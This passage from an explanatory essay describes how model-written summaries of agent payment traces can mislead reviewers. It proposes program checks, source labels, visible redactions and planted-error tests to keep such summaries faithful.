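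A program can catch it by selecting every ledger entry for the order before the model writes anything. The program then compares the entries' total with the grant and the final report, and requires the view to include both mismatches. The model still chooses the wording, but the program determines which payments count.

*Unearned trust.* A well-written view can make readers more confident without making them more accurate, as the confidence scores in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study suggest. A green tick next to "refund completed" would be especially risky if it were based only on the agent's report. The view should give the source of each confirmation, for example "the agent reported this" or "the payment ledger shows this". It should also mark unchecked items separately as "not checked", because readers may otherwise take a missing mark as approval.

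Redaction can prevent a customer from challenging a shop's claim. Suppose the shop asks the customer to return €40, and the customer replies that only one refund arrived. To settle this, the customer needs the date, amount and bank reference of each payment. If the shop had removed the references as sensitive payment data, the customer would have to take its word for the second refund. In a dispute about an agent's authority, the missing item might instead be the record granting that authority.

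A redacted field should therefore leave a visible gap showing the field's identifier and the reason it was removed. The customer can then ask a reviewer with access to the original to check that field. Shi and DiFranzo also recommend preserving the relevant evidence once a dispute begins, so that routine deletion doesn't remove it.

### Checks on a view that a model wrote

Several checks can keep such a view close to its source:

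1. A program verifies that every cited identifier exists and that the entry comes from the right kind of writer. A claim that money arrived should cite the ledger, not the agent's report.
2. The program copies names, amounts, times and statuses from the entries, so the model never retypes them.
3. The program lists the entries that the view must include, such as every payment, error, permission and override, along with any totals or conflicts between records.
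4. A second model or a person checks whether each cited entry supports the sentence. "The customer returned the money (p2)" would pass the first check, because p2 exists and comes from the ledger, but it should fail this one.
5. The firm stores a hash of the source record, the version of the projection rule and the finished view, so an auditor can later establish what the reader saw.

Vineis and colleagues' results support checking pointers with a program, although they tested several parts of their pipeline together. The third check, which matters most for the refund, is based on the example rather than on an experiment. None of the five checks can restore an entry missing from the source record, and readers rarely notice such gaps on their own.

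A firm can test its trace views by planting mistakes in a sample of traces, such as a second refund or an expired grant, and counting how many its staff find. It should also record how confident the staff are, because a view that raises their confidence without helping them find more mistakes needs changing, even if they like it.
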